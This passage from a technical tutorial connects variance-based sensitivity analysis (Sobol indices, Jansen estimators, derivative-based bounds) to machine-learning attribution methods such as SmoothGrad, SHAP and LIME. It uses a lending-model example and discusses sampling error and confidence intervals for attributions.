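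Suppose that the three features in the linear lending model are independent. Each has a standard deviation of 1, so each contributes its squared coefficient to the variance of the output: 0.36 for income, 0.25 for debt and 0.16 for postcode. Income therefore accounts for 47% of the variance, debt for 32% and postcode for 21%. These shares are the first-order indices, and the total indices are the same because the model has no interactions. Postcode had the largest integrated-gradients score for the refused applicant, but it has the smallest index across the population. The ripple that made the raw gradient erratic changes postcode's index by only 0.0002.

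### Estimating the indices

Exact calculation is rarely possible for a real model, so analysts estimate the indices by running the model many times. Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, explain the usual design:

1. Draw two independent matrices of inputs, A and B. Each has N rows, one for each sampled case, and d columns, one for each input.
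2. For each input i, copy A and replace its column i with column i of B. This gives d mixed matrices, $A_B^{(i)}$.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the mixed matrices, which takes N(d + 2) runs.
4. Estimate both indices with formulas such as Jansen's:

$$\hat S_i=1-\frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\big[f(B)_v-f(A_B^{(i)})_v\big]^2}{V(Y)},\qquad \hat T_i=\frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\big[f(A)_v-f(A_B^{(i)})_v\big]^2}{V(Y)}$$

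The formulas work because half the average squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution equals its variance. A row of A and the matching mixed row differ only in input i, so the differences between their outputs measure the variance that input i causes while the other inputs stay fixed. A row of B and the matching mixed row share only input i, so the differences between their outputs measure the variance that remains when input i is fixed. Subtracting this from the total variance gives the main effect.

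Suppose one row of A is the refused applicant, (−0.5, 0.4, 2), who scores 1.3, and the matching row of B is someone with values (1, 0, −1). The mixed row for postcode is the refused applicant with the other person's postcode, (−0.5, 0.4, −1), and it scores 0.1. Half the squared difference between the applicant's score and the mixed row's score is 1.2²/2 = 0.72. A single row gives a poor estimate, but the average over thousands of rows approaches 0.16, and dividing that by the total variance of 0.77 gives the 21% above.

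To estimate the total index, the auditor therefore swaps postcodes on thousands of applications and records how the scores change. If the model never uses postcode, every difference is zero and so is Jansen's estimate, however small the sample. This makes the total index useful for testing the claim that a model ignores a feature. If 3,000 random swaps change no score, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one swap in 1,000 would change one.

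*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tests eight formulas for the total index on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs, varying the sampling method, the input distributions and the number of runs. Jansen's formula was among the most accurate, both for ranking inputs and for estimating the indices themselves. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* describes a problem with a common pairing of Jansen's total formula with a different first-order formula.

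According to that 2020 paper, the pair can return a first-order index larger than the total index, which is impossible for the true values. An auditor who sees this needs more samples or a better formula.

The number of runs grows with the number of inputs. With N = 5,000, the lender's three-feature model needs 25,000 runs, which take almost no time. An image with 784 pixels would need 786,000 runs even with N = 1,000, whereas SmoothGrad might use 50 gradients to explain one image. For slow models, analysts often fit a fast approximation, called an emulator, to a limited number of runs and analyze that instead. *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008) takes this approach and warns that the estimates can vary a lot when the emulator is inaccurate. Other methods use existing data instead of new runs. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*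 (2025) tests some of these on functions with up to 1,000 inputs.

### Error bars, convergence and noise floors

Standard software can compute a bootstrap interval for every index without new model runs. The bootstrap draws N rows at random, with replacement, from the existing N and recomputes the indices. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and uses the spread of the results to set the interval.

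An example in the tutorial by Mohammadi and colleagues shows how useful these intervals are. It uses the function 3X₁² + X₂X₃ − 2X₄, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and N = 5,000. The tutorial's table of exact values wrongly gives X₂ a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.041. Because X₃ averages ½, X₂ has a main effect, and the correct indices are 0.0176 and 0.0235. The software's 95% intervals, 0.011 to 0.024 and 0.022 to 0.025, contain the correct values and exclude the table's, although the tutorial describes the estimates as close to the values in the table.

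A second R package, run on the same sample matrices, gave an interval of −0.007 to 0.047 for the first-order index of X₂, which was too wide to establish that X₂ had any main effect. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a small effect is detectable.

Analysts also check convergence by increasing N until the estimates settle. With purely random samples, halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs. Many instead use Sobol' sequences, which spread the points more evenly and let analysts add more later.

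Another check uses a dummy, an extra input that has no effect on the model's output. Its true index is zero, so any nonzero estimate is error and can serve as a noise floor. Puy and colleagues demonstrate this on the G function, a standard test function with eight inputs of very unequal importance. After 10,240 runs, they estimated the total index of the third input at 0.035, with an interval of 0.030 to 0.039. The dummy's estimated index was higher, so they concluded that the third input's effect was indistinguishable from error.

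That conclusion was too cautious, because the third input's exact total index is 0.034. They had estimated this index with Jansen's formula, which always gives a dummy input a value of exactly zero, so the dummy's higher value must have come from a different, noisier formula. A noise floor is a fair comparison only if it comes from the same formula as the index. For Jansen's total index, the bootstrap interval is a better guide.

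Analysts should also state the purpose of the analysis, because it determines which index to use. To rank inputs (factor prioritization), they usually use the first-order index. To find inputs they can safely hold constant (factor fixing), they use the total index. Using the first-order index for factor fixing can lead to large errors. In the Ishigami function, for example, x₃ has a first-order index of zero, but fixing it at 0 would reduce the output's variance from 13.8 to 6.6. The two indices also rank different inputs first in this function, so a claim that one feature matters more than another should specify the index.

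### Analyses that change one factor at a time

Published sensitivity analyses often fall short of these standards. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed 324 journal articles from 2012 to 2017, drawn from the 20 most cited search results in each of 19 fields. They excluded 44, mostly because these contained no real sensitivity or uncertainty analysis. Of the remaining 280, 34% varied one factor at a time, 41% used a global method, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. In economics and finance, eight papers varied one factor at a time and five used a global method.

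The paper's abstract gives 42% instead of 34% because it uses a different denominator. The table of results by field lists 215 one-at-a-time analyses and 297 global ones, counting a paper once for each field it belongs to, and 215 is 42% of the total. The preprint, *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), reports the same split as 42% and 58%. The published paper's conclusion gives a range from over 20% to as much as 65%. The lower figure assumes that every model of unclear form was linear, in which case changing one factor at a time is adequate. The 34% describes the sample most directly, but the sample contains only highly cited papers. Saltelli and colleagues argue that less cited work is probably no better, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

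A one-at-a-time analysis changes one input while keeping the others at their usual values, so it cannot detect interactions. It also explores very little of the input space. If the inputs fill a cube, changing one at a time from the center never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside. With ten inputs, that sphere takes up only 0.25% of the cube's volume. The Ishigami function is an extreme case. If an analysis starts at the origin and moves each input in turn to its minimum and maximum, −π and π, the output is 0 every time, so none of the three inputs would appear to matter.

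Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why one-at-a-time analysis persists. Many researchers lack training in statistics and copy the methods of well-known papers. One-at-a-time results are also easier to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. Some modelers may avoid global methods because an honest analysis could reveal that their predictions are too uncertain to be useful.

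A gradient is also a one-at-a-time method by the paper's definition, so the criticism applies to an auditor who uses one applicant's gradient to support a claim about all applicants. It does not apply if the auditor only wants to know how a small change in that applicant's postcode would affect the score.

### Choices that change the answer

An index depends on the chosen input distribution as well as on the model. If the lender expands into a region where postcode default rates vary twice as much, postcode's share of the variance rises from 21% to 51% and income's falls from 47% to 29%, even though the model stays the same. An auditor should therefore report the input distribution along with the index. Puy and colleagues say analysts must ultimately rely on their own expertise to choose distributions, and should justify the choice fully.

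The indices also depend on which output the auditor analyzes. The lender's score has no interactions, but the decision to refuse anyone above 0.9 does, because a bad postcode changes the decision only for applicants who are already near the cutoff. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the lender refuses about 15% of applicants, and the first-order indices for the decision are about 25% for income, 16% for debt and 10% for postcode. Interactions account for the other half of the variance. An auditor investigating refusals should therefore analyze the decision rather than the score.

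Puy and colleagues caution that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the output is highly skewed or has several peaks. *The future of sensitivity analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021) describes alternatives that compare the whole distribution of the output before and after fixing an input. Variance indices also have no sign, so postcode's 21% does not show whether a worse postcode raises or lowers the score, although a plot of its main effect would.

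### Machine-learning interpretation as sensitivity analysis

*Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) argues that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis. Both study how a system's inputs affect its output, and the paper's framework includes saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values. It also argues that machine-learning researchers developed their methods largely in isolation, failed to credit earlier work and missed useful ideas.

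Partial dependence, a popular method that Jerome Friedman introduced to machine learning in 2001, plots a model's average prediction as one feature changes. For independent inputs, the plot is the feature's main effect from the Sobol–Hoeffding decomposition plus the constant $f_0$. Machine-learning researchers have only recently begun to measure the importance of groups of features, which sensitivity analysts had studied for decades.

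The paper also identifies practices that machine learning lacks. Sensitivity analysts often screen inputs with a method that needs few model runs, then use many more runs to study the important ones. They define tasks, such as ranking inputs or holding unimportant ones constant, and choose an index for each task. In machine learning, Scholbeck and colleagues say, the method often determines what "importance" means, so scores from different methods may not be comparable. They also point to sensitivity auditing, which examines a model's assumptions and purpose as well as its numbers.

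The broad claim is easy to accept because it relies on a definition of sensitivity analysis that covers almost any study of inputs and outputs. The claim alone does not show that machine learning lost anything. The practices missing from machine learning are better evidence of a loss. For example, SmoothGrad lacks a standard error.

Methods from sensitivity analysis do not always transfer easily to machine learning. Analysts can often run a physical simulation on any combination of inputs and trust the result. But a machine-learning model is trained on data in which features are correlated, and mixing the columns of A and B can create applicants unlike any in those data. Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that machine learning has contributed methods for correlated inputs, including some based on Shapley values.

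Sensitivity analysis also has some of the problems attributed to machine learning. Razavi and colleagues, a group of 26 researchers in the field, complain that it is still defined more by its methods than by its purposes. Different methods can give conflicting results for the same problem, and researchers tend to use whichever one they know best. Sensitivity analysis does offer auditors indices with exact definitions and established ways to estimate their error, but it has no single agreed definition of importance.

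## What noise-averaged gradients say about variance

SmoothGrad and variance-based sensitivity analysis compute related quantities. A Sobol index is defined over a distribution of inputs, and SmoothGrad provides one by making noisy copies of the refused applicant, in which each feature varies independently around the applicant's value with standard deviation σ. Over that distribution, SmoothGrad gives a lower bound on each feature's first-order index, and SmoothGrad-squared gives an upper bound on its total index.

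Sensitivity analysts arrived at averaged derivatives by their own route, which Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, trace back to the Morris method. That method changes one input at a time from many random starting points and records the mean and standard deviation of the resulting slopes. These are close relatives of SmoothGrad and the square root of VarGrad. Opposite slopes cancelled in the mean, so later analysts averaged absolute slopes instead. The derivative-based sensitivity measure uses exact derivatives and squares them:

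$$\nu_i=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(X)\right)^2\right]$$

If X is the applicant plus Gaussian noise, this is the value that SmoothGrad-squared approaches with many copies.

### Deriving the bounds

Let X = x + ε, where ε is the noise, and let V be the variance of f(X). Let $SG_i$ and $SG^2_i$ stand for the exact averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, without sampling error. If f has no jumps and these averages are finite, then

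$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(SG_i)^2}{V}\;\le\; S_i\;\le\; T_i\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2\,SG^2_i}{V}$$

The lower bound takes three steps:

1. Stein's identity, which comes from integrating by parts against the Gaussian density, gives $\mathbb E[\varepsilon_i f(X)]=\sigma^2 SG_i$.
2. In the Sobol–Hoeffding decomposition, only the main effect $f_i$ contributes to the left side of that identity. Every other piece averages to zero when multiplied by $\varepsilon_i$. So $\mathbb E[\varepsilon_i f_i(X_i)]=\sigma^2 SG_i$.
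3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this average is at most $\sigma^2 V_i$, where $V_i$ is the variance of the main effect. Dividing by $\sigma^2V$ gives the bound.

The lower bound equals the squared correlation between feature i and the output, which is the share of the output's variance that a linear fit on that feature explains.

The middle inequality holds because the total index adds interactions to the first-order index. The upper bound comes from the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of one Gaussian variable by σ² times its average squared derivative. If we fix all features except i, we can apply the inequality to f as a function of $x_i$ alone. Averaging over the other features then turns the variance into the numerator of the total index and the average squared derivative into $SG^2_i$.

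The distance between the outer bounds is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{VarGrad}_i/V$, so VarGrad measures how much the two averages leave open about a feature's share.

The individual bounds come from sensitivity analysis. Sobol' and Kucherenko proved the upper bound for uniform and normal inputs, and Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) extended it to a broad class of continuous distributions in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*. Kucherenko and Iooss give a lower bound on the total index that weakens as the input's mean moves away from zero. For the applicant's postcode of 2 with σ = 0.1, their bound is about 400 times smaller than the one above. Using the noise ε instead of X removes the problem. Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss (2019) give the sharper version in *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices* and point out that it also bounds the first-order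 index.

The new step, which needs no new theorem, is to combine these results and use SmoothGrad's noise as the input distribution. The gap then equals VarGrad. Earlier work, such as *Derivative-based Shapley value for global sensitivity analysis and machine learning explainability* (2023), had already brought derivative-based measures into machine learning.

### The refused applicant's bounds

For the lending model with the ripple in postcode and σ = 0.1, V is 0.0079. The model has no interactions, so each feature's first-order and total indices are equal.

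| Feature | Lower bound | Exact index | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Debt | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Postcode | 20% | 23% | 61% |

Income and debt have a VarGrad of zero, so the bounds on each feature's share of the variance coincide and give the exact share. Postcode has the highest SmoothGrad-squared score but the smallest share. Ranking the three features by the absolute value of SmoothGrad puts them in the right order.

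Expanding the model in Hermite polynomials, the standard orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian inputs, explains the error. The variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, and a feature's total index counts once each term that involves the feature. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) gives the matching formula for the derivative-based measure, which multiplies each squared coefficient by the polynomial's degree in that feature, so a quadratic term counts twice and a tenth-degree term ten times. SmoothGrad keeps only the coefficient of the term that is linear in that feature and involves no others.

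The ripple adds 0.0002 to the variance but 0.0032, 16 times as much, to the upper bound before division by V, so on average it acts like a polynomial of degree 16. The upper bound is exact only if the output is a straight line in feature i whenever the other features are fixed, although the slope may depend on those features.

### A stable score of zero

The function f = x₁ + x₂x₃ causes the opposite problem. Its derivatives are 1, x₃ and x₂. With noise centered at the origin, x₂ and x₃ average to zero, so SmoothGrad is (1, 0, 0) for every σ. The variance of f is σ² from x₁ plus σ⁴ from x₂x₃, so the interaction accounts for σ²/(1 + σ²) of the total.

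| σ | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-squared | Total indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.25, 0.25) | 80%, 20%, 20% |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 4, 4) | 20%, 80%, 80% |

The total indices add up to more than 100% because the interaction counts toward both x₂ and x₃. The upper bound is exact here because the function is linear in each input when the other two are fixed.

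SmoothGrad's zeros for x₂ and x₃ are correct as measures of main effects, because neither input has one. They are also very stable. Changing the seed barely moves them, changing σ leaves their limit at zero, and averaging over more noisy copies only narrows the error bar. But at σ = 2, an auditor who concluded from them that the model ignores x₂ and x₃ would miss the source of 80% of the variance.

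The exact zeros are specific to the origin, but SmoothGrad omits the interaction at other points too. At (0, 1, 1), SmoothGrad is (1, 1, 1), and with σ = 2 the three lower bounds add up to only 43% of the variance; the interaction accounts for the other 57%. This sum is a useful check on any SmoothGrad explanation because it equals the share of the variance that the best linear fit explains. For the lending model it is 97%, so SmoothGrad leaves out very little there.

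Averaging the signed gradient over a wider region does not fix the problem. For the Ishigami function, a common test function in sensitivity analysis, the average derivative over the whole domain is zero for all three inputs. The function has the same value at both ends of each input's range, so its increases and decreases cancel.

The 2019 paper by Roustant and colleagues offers a partial remedy, which is to add the averages of the mixed second derivatives to the lower bound:

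$$T_i\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma^2(SG_i)^2+\sigma^4\sum_{j\ne i}\left(\mathbb E\left[\dfrac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(X)\right]\right)^2}{V}$$

For x₂ in the example, the mixed derivative with x₃ is 1 everywhere, and the new bound equals the total index. A ReLU network has no useful second derivatives, but its smoothed version does, and *SmoothHess* (2023) proves that gradients alone are enough to estimate them. By Stein's identity, one can multiply each noisy gradient by the noise that produced it, average the products and divide by σ².

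### The noise level decides the ranking

In the table above, x₁ has the largest total index when σ is below 1 and the smallest when σ is above 1. Both rankings are correct, because small changes to the inputs affect the output mainly through x₁ and large ones mainly through the product. A claim that x₁ matters more than x₂ is therefore incomplete unless it specifies σ. Sarpong and Commey list the perturbation distribution as one of five choices that define an attribution, and want studies to report such choices with the scores.

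The bounds also hold if each feature has its own noise level $\sigma_i$. Multiplying each derivative by $\sigma_i$ cancels any change of units. However, the auditor then has to justify each noise level, because doubling the noise on one feature can raise that feature's share.

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a standard way to choose σ for SmoothGrad-squared. They look for the noise level at which the frequencies the method picks up best match those in the model. For Gaussian noise, this means maximizing $\sigma^{5/2}$ times the average squared gradient. The criterion rests on the formula that wrongly predicted the ripple would nearly vanish. For x₁ + x₂x₃, the three inputs' scores add up to $\sigma^{5/2}(1+2\sigma^2)$, which grows without bound as σ increases, so the criterion selects no σ. Taking σ from the audit question seems better. An auditor who asks about differences of half a standard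 deviation between postcodes should use noise of about that size.

### What the upper bound can settle

A small upper bound is strong evidence that a feature has little influence in the neighborhood. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) suggests treating an input as unimportant if its bound is below, say, 5%. Lamboni and colleagues tried the bound on a test function with 20 inputs, only the first ten of which had much influence. Inputs 11 to 14 had bounds of at most 1.4%, so the 5% threshold would have correctly classified all four as unimportant.

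A large upper bound is weak evidence that an input accounts for much of the variance. In the same test, the third input had a bound of 798% of the variance, although its total index was 16.5%. The ninth input had the largest total index, 19.2%, and a bound of only 23%.

The Ishigami function also shows how far the rankings can differ. Its inputs are uniform, so the constant in the bound is 4 instead of σ². Direct calculation gives upper bounds on the total indices of 223% for x₁, 708% for x₂ and 317% for x₃. Squared derivatives therefore rank x₁ last, although it has the largest total index. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two rankings can be very different in highly nonlinear models. On a test function that multiplies eight separate terms, however, the bounds ranked the inputs correctly, even though the largest bound was 383%.

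The bound is attractive because it requires little computation. Reverse-mode differentiation, the standard way to compute gradients in neural networks, gives every derivative at once and takes at most four to six times as much computation as running the model. For a 784-pixel image, 1,000 gradients therefore take no more computation than about 6,000 runs, compared with 786,000 runs for the usual Sobol design. The outputs at the noisy copies also provide the estimate of V.

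The guarantee applies to the exact average, not to every estimate of it. In a test with four inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss found that the estimated bound could fall below the true total index when it was computed from fewer than 30 samples. A small sample can easily miss a narrow region where the model is steep.

The requirement that the function have no jumps matters more for audits. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss explain that a derivative of zero almost everywhere does not show that an input has no effect, because the function can still rise where the derivative does not exist. Decision trees have such jumps, and so does the lender's decision. The decision's derivative is zero on both sides of the cutoff, so SmoothGrad-squared would give every feature an attribution of zero. The bounds therefore apply to the lender's score but not to its decisions.

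### Tighter inequalities

Recent work tries to bring the upper bound closer to the total index. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, multiply the squared derivative by a weight that depends on the input's value:

$$T_i\le C_i\,\frac{\mathbb E\left[w_i(X_i)\left(\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(X)\right)^2\right]}{V}$$

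The constant $C_i$ depends on the weight and the input's distribution. For any suitable increasing or decreasing curve, they can construct a weight that makes the inequality exact when the feature acts through that curve. In practice, they estimate the feature's main effect from a small sample and build the weight from that estimate. In one of their tests, which has five interacting inputs, the most important input has a total index of 64%, while direct calculation gives an unweighted bound of 207%. With 150 samples, the estimated weight gave the only useful bound for that input.

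SmoothGrad would gain less from this. For Gaussian noise, the weight that suits a straight line is constant, so the inequality reduces to the ordinary one. A weight built from the main effect has a guarantee only if that effect always rises or always falls. Postcode's effect in the lending model does neither, because of the ripple. Heredia and colleagues had similar trouble in a flood model, where dyke height had a non-monotonic effect on cost and every upper bound was rough.

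Estimating the index itself may work better in such cases. Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions*, fit an expansion to both a model's outputs and its gradients, then calculate the indices from the expansion's squared coefficients. They report accurate indices for a flood model from limited data. An auditor could fit a similar expansion, using Hermite polynomials, on SmoothGrad's noisy copies of an input. This is realistic for a credit model with a few features, but an image has too many possible interactions to include them all.

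### From the neighborhood to real applicants

All these shares describe the noise around one applicant. Suppose a lender's model is

$$f(x)=-0.6\,x_{\text{income}}+\max(0,\;x_{\text{debt}}-2)\,x_{\text{postcode}}$$

so that postcode matters only for people with debt above 2. For an applicant with debt of 0.4, noise of σ = 0.1 almost never reaches that region, and the upper bound for postcode is practically zero. It correctly clears postcode near this applicant, but the model still uses postcode for heavily indebted people.

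A feature's share of the local variance also does not explain a refusal. In the rippled lending model, the noisy copies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.09, and the applicant's score is 0.4 above the cutoff. The lender would refuse almost every copy, so the features that cause most of the variation among the copies are not necessarily the ones that put the applicant over the cutoff.

To make a claim about all applicants, an auditor can average the squared gradients over real applications instead of noisy copies, using the constant that fits each feature's distribution. The standard bounds then require the features to be independent, but income and debt are not. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends the weighted inequalities to inputs that depend on one another within separate groups, and reports more accurate results on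 a flood model than classical inequalities. If postcode is independent of income and debt, an auditor could put it in a separate group and use this approach to bound the joint influence of income and debt.

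## Sampling error: how much of an attribution is chance

Sampling error is the part of an attribution that changes when an auditor reruns the same method with a new random seed, keeping the model, the input and the settings fixed. The bounds in the previous section used exact averages, but an auditor must estimate those averages from a limited number of samples.

### Where the randomness enters

The only random part of SmoothGrad is the noise it adds to the input, and the only random part of LIME is how it alters copies of the input. LIME's linear model keeps only a few features by default, so a small difference between two sets of copies can add a feature to the explanation or remove one.

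SHAP can randomly sample both coalitions, which are subsets of features treated as known, and the background rows that supply values for the other features. Kernel SHAP, the usual version for models of any type, samples coalitions when there are too many to evaluate them all, then fits a regression to the model's outputs. Tutorials for the SHAP software commonly use 100 background rows, usually from the training data.

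For the refused applicant in the linear lending model, the SHAP values depend on the choice of background rows but not on the choice of coalitions. Postcode's SHAP value is 0.4 × (2 − m), where m is the average postcode value in the background. If the features are independent, the average of 100 random rows has a standard error of 0.1. The SHAP values are then 0.80 for postcode, 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt, with standard errors of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05. Postcode ranks first in almost every run. Income and debt differ by 0.10 with a standard error of 0.078, so about one run in ten would rank debt above income. A lender that gives applicants two reasons for a refusal would sometimes give a different second reason when it reran the software.

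### How often reruns change a SHAP explanation

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this on four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (also tree-based) and two kinds of neural network. The study explained each test case five times with 100 background rows and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table gives results for Kernel SHAP on the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

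| Dataset | Features | Top feature not the same in all five runs | Top feature differs between two runs | Top three differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 8.1% | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 11.4% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 67.7% | 42.9% | 49% |

On the fourth dataset, which uses US census data to predict income, the top three differed in 24% of comparisons.

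Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for the model and the explainer to distinguish the explainer's seed noise from the effects of retraining. They redrew the background rows five times for one trained model, then retrained the model five times with the same explainer settings. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, while redrawing the background rows caused more on the two large ones.

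The explainer's seed did not control which coalitions Kernel SHAP sampled, so Hwang and colleagues do not conclude that the background rows caused all of the explainer's variation. But their settings help separate the two sources. On the three datasets with ten or fewer features, Kernel SHAP had enough model runs to cover every coalition, so only the background could vary. On German Credit, it used about 1,000 of the 65,536 coalitions. Using the whole training set as the background reduced disagreement on Diabetes to practically zero. On German Credit, the top three features still differed in about 9–13% of comparisons for the neural networks, and coalition sampling is the only obvious source of the remaining disagreement.

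The scores themselves moved very little. For almost every pair of runs, the distance between whole attributions stayed within the level that the researchers set as a reference for random variation. The rankings probably changed because many features have nearly equal scores, so tiny changes reorder them. An auditor's claim that a feature contributed about 0.05 may be reliable even when a claim that it ranked first is not.

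An explanation can be unstable even when the model is confident in its prediction. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but over five runs the score for loan size ranged from 0.018 to 0.088 and its rank varied from first to sixth. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. This applicant is an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

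Replacing the random rows with K-Means cluster centers, which summarize the training data, nearly eliminates disagreement between runs but changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those found using all the training data in 89% of K-Means explanations, compared with 6% of explanations that used random rows. An auditor who checked only for repeatability would therefore choose the less accurate method.

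Using more background rows reduces sampling error. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. When the software covers every coalition of features, a SHAP value is the average of the values that each background row would give on its own, so the spread of those values gives a standard error from a single run. Repeated runs are also practical for one disputed decision. Explaining 9,000 applicants once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each.

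### Two pixels

Suppose SmoothGrad gives one pixel a score of 0.30 and another 0.24, using 50 noisy copies. The gradient has a standard deviation of 0.5 at each pixel, and the two gradients are uncorrelated. Each score has a standard error of 0.5/√50 = 0.071, and their difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2+0.5^2}{50}}=0.10$$

The observed difference of 0.06 is only 0.6 standard errors. An interval of two standard errors on either side runs from −0.14 to 0.26, so the data do not show which pixel has the higher score.

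Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the number of samples needed to separate two scores:

$$n=\left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(s_i^2+s_j^2)$$

Here the $\hat\phi$ are the two scores, the s are the standard deviations of single samples, and z is the required number of standard errors. For two standard errors, n = (2/0.06)² × 0.5, or about 556. This is a planning estimate, because the true difference could be much smaller than 0.06 or have the opposite sign. Even if the true difference is exactly 0.06, random error leaves only about a 50% chance that 556 copies will show a difference of at least two standard errors. An 80% chance requires about 1,120 copies.

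Gradients at neighboring pixels are often correlated because they are computed from the same noisy copies. An auditor can account for this by recording the difference between two pixels' gradients in each copy and taking the standard error of those differences. With a correlation of 0.5, the number of copies required falls from 556 to 278.

### Thousands of pixels

A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels and 306,936 pairs of pixels. If every pixel had the same true score, about 15,000 pairs would still test as different at a 5% false-positive rate. Chance also inflates the highest score. If all 784 true scores were zero and the errors were independent, with the standard error of 0.071 from the example, the largest absolute score would typically be about 0.24, the same as the second pixel's score above.

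The same problem appeared in a 2009 neuroscience study, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model whose weights are random, and finds internal activity that correlates significantly with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual 5% level.

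The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 306,936 pairs, it raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 5.2, and separating the two example pixels then takes about 3,800 copies. For an image with 50,176 pixels, it takes about 6,100. The increase is large but manageable. Near ties are a bigger obstacle. If 784 scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, separating each pixel from the next would take more than 13 million copies, even without a correction. An auditor can avoid much of this sampling by choosing a few comparisons in advance, or by grouping pixels into regions, since twenty regions have only 190 pairs.

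An auditor who only wants to confirm the top feature does not need to correct for comparing every pair of features. Goldwasser and Hooker use a test that accounts for the feature being chosen because it scored highest. It often reduces to an ordinary two-sided test against the runner-up. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed scores, but error rates stayed within the chosen limits in all 60 of their settings with existing SHAP scores.

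The test also leaves many rankings unconfirmed. On German Credit, with 20 features in this version, Goldwasser and Hooker could not confirm even the top SHAP feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. Repeating the test as samples accumulate and stopping once the result is significant makes a false positive more likely. Their algorithms avoid this by using a test that remains valid under continuous checking, or by discarding the old samples for two features after a comparison between them fails.

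### Other ways to put an interval on an attribution

A standard error is easy to compute when a score is a plain average, but Kernel SHAP's scores are regression coefficients. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) showed how to estimate their uncertainty. In 250 runs on one census-income prediction, nearly all of the error came from random variation rather than bias. Covert and Lee found that the estimates converged faster when each sampled coalition was paired with its complement, the features it leaves out. *SHAP@k* (2023) uses confidence intervals to identify the k highest-scoring features.

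The bootstrap works for quantities with no convenient formula for their sampling error, such as a rank. If an auditor repeatedly resampled the 50 noisy copies, the first pixel would rank above the second in about 73% of the repetitions. Each draw should take all of a copy's gradients together, to preserve the correlations between pixels.

Three other approaches use different inputs and answer different questions. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) refits the model on resampled training data. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score, the Explanation Reliability Index.

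| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | Samples from one run | An interval for a score or a difference | No extra model runs |
| Bootstrap | The same samples, redrawn | An interval for any statistic, including a rank | No extra model runs |
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | Altered copies and the model's outputs | An interval for each score and a measure of misfit | About the same as LIME or Kernel SHAP |
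| RoSHAP | Training data and a procedure for fitting the model | The distribution of scores across refits and a ranking | 10 to 1,000 refits in its simulation |
| Explanation Reliability Index | An explainer, a type of small change and a distance measure | One number between 0 and 1 | One new explanation per change |

#### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack and colleagues treat the model's output on each altered copy of the input as a linear function of the features plus random error, with less error for copies closer to the original. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution for each coefficient. Its center is the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP score, and the range containing 95% of the probability is a credible interval.

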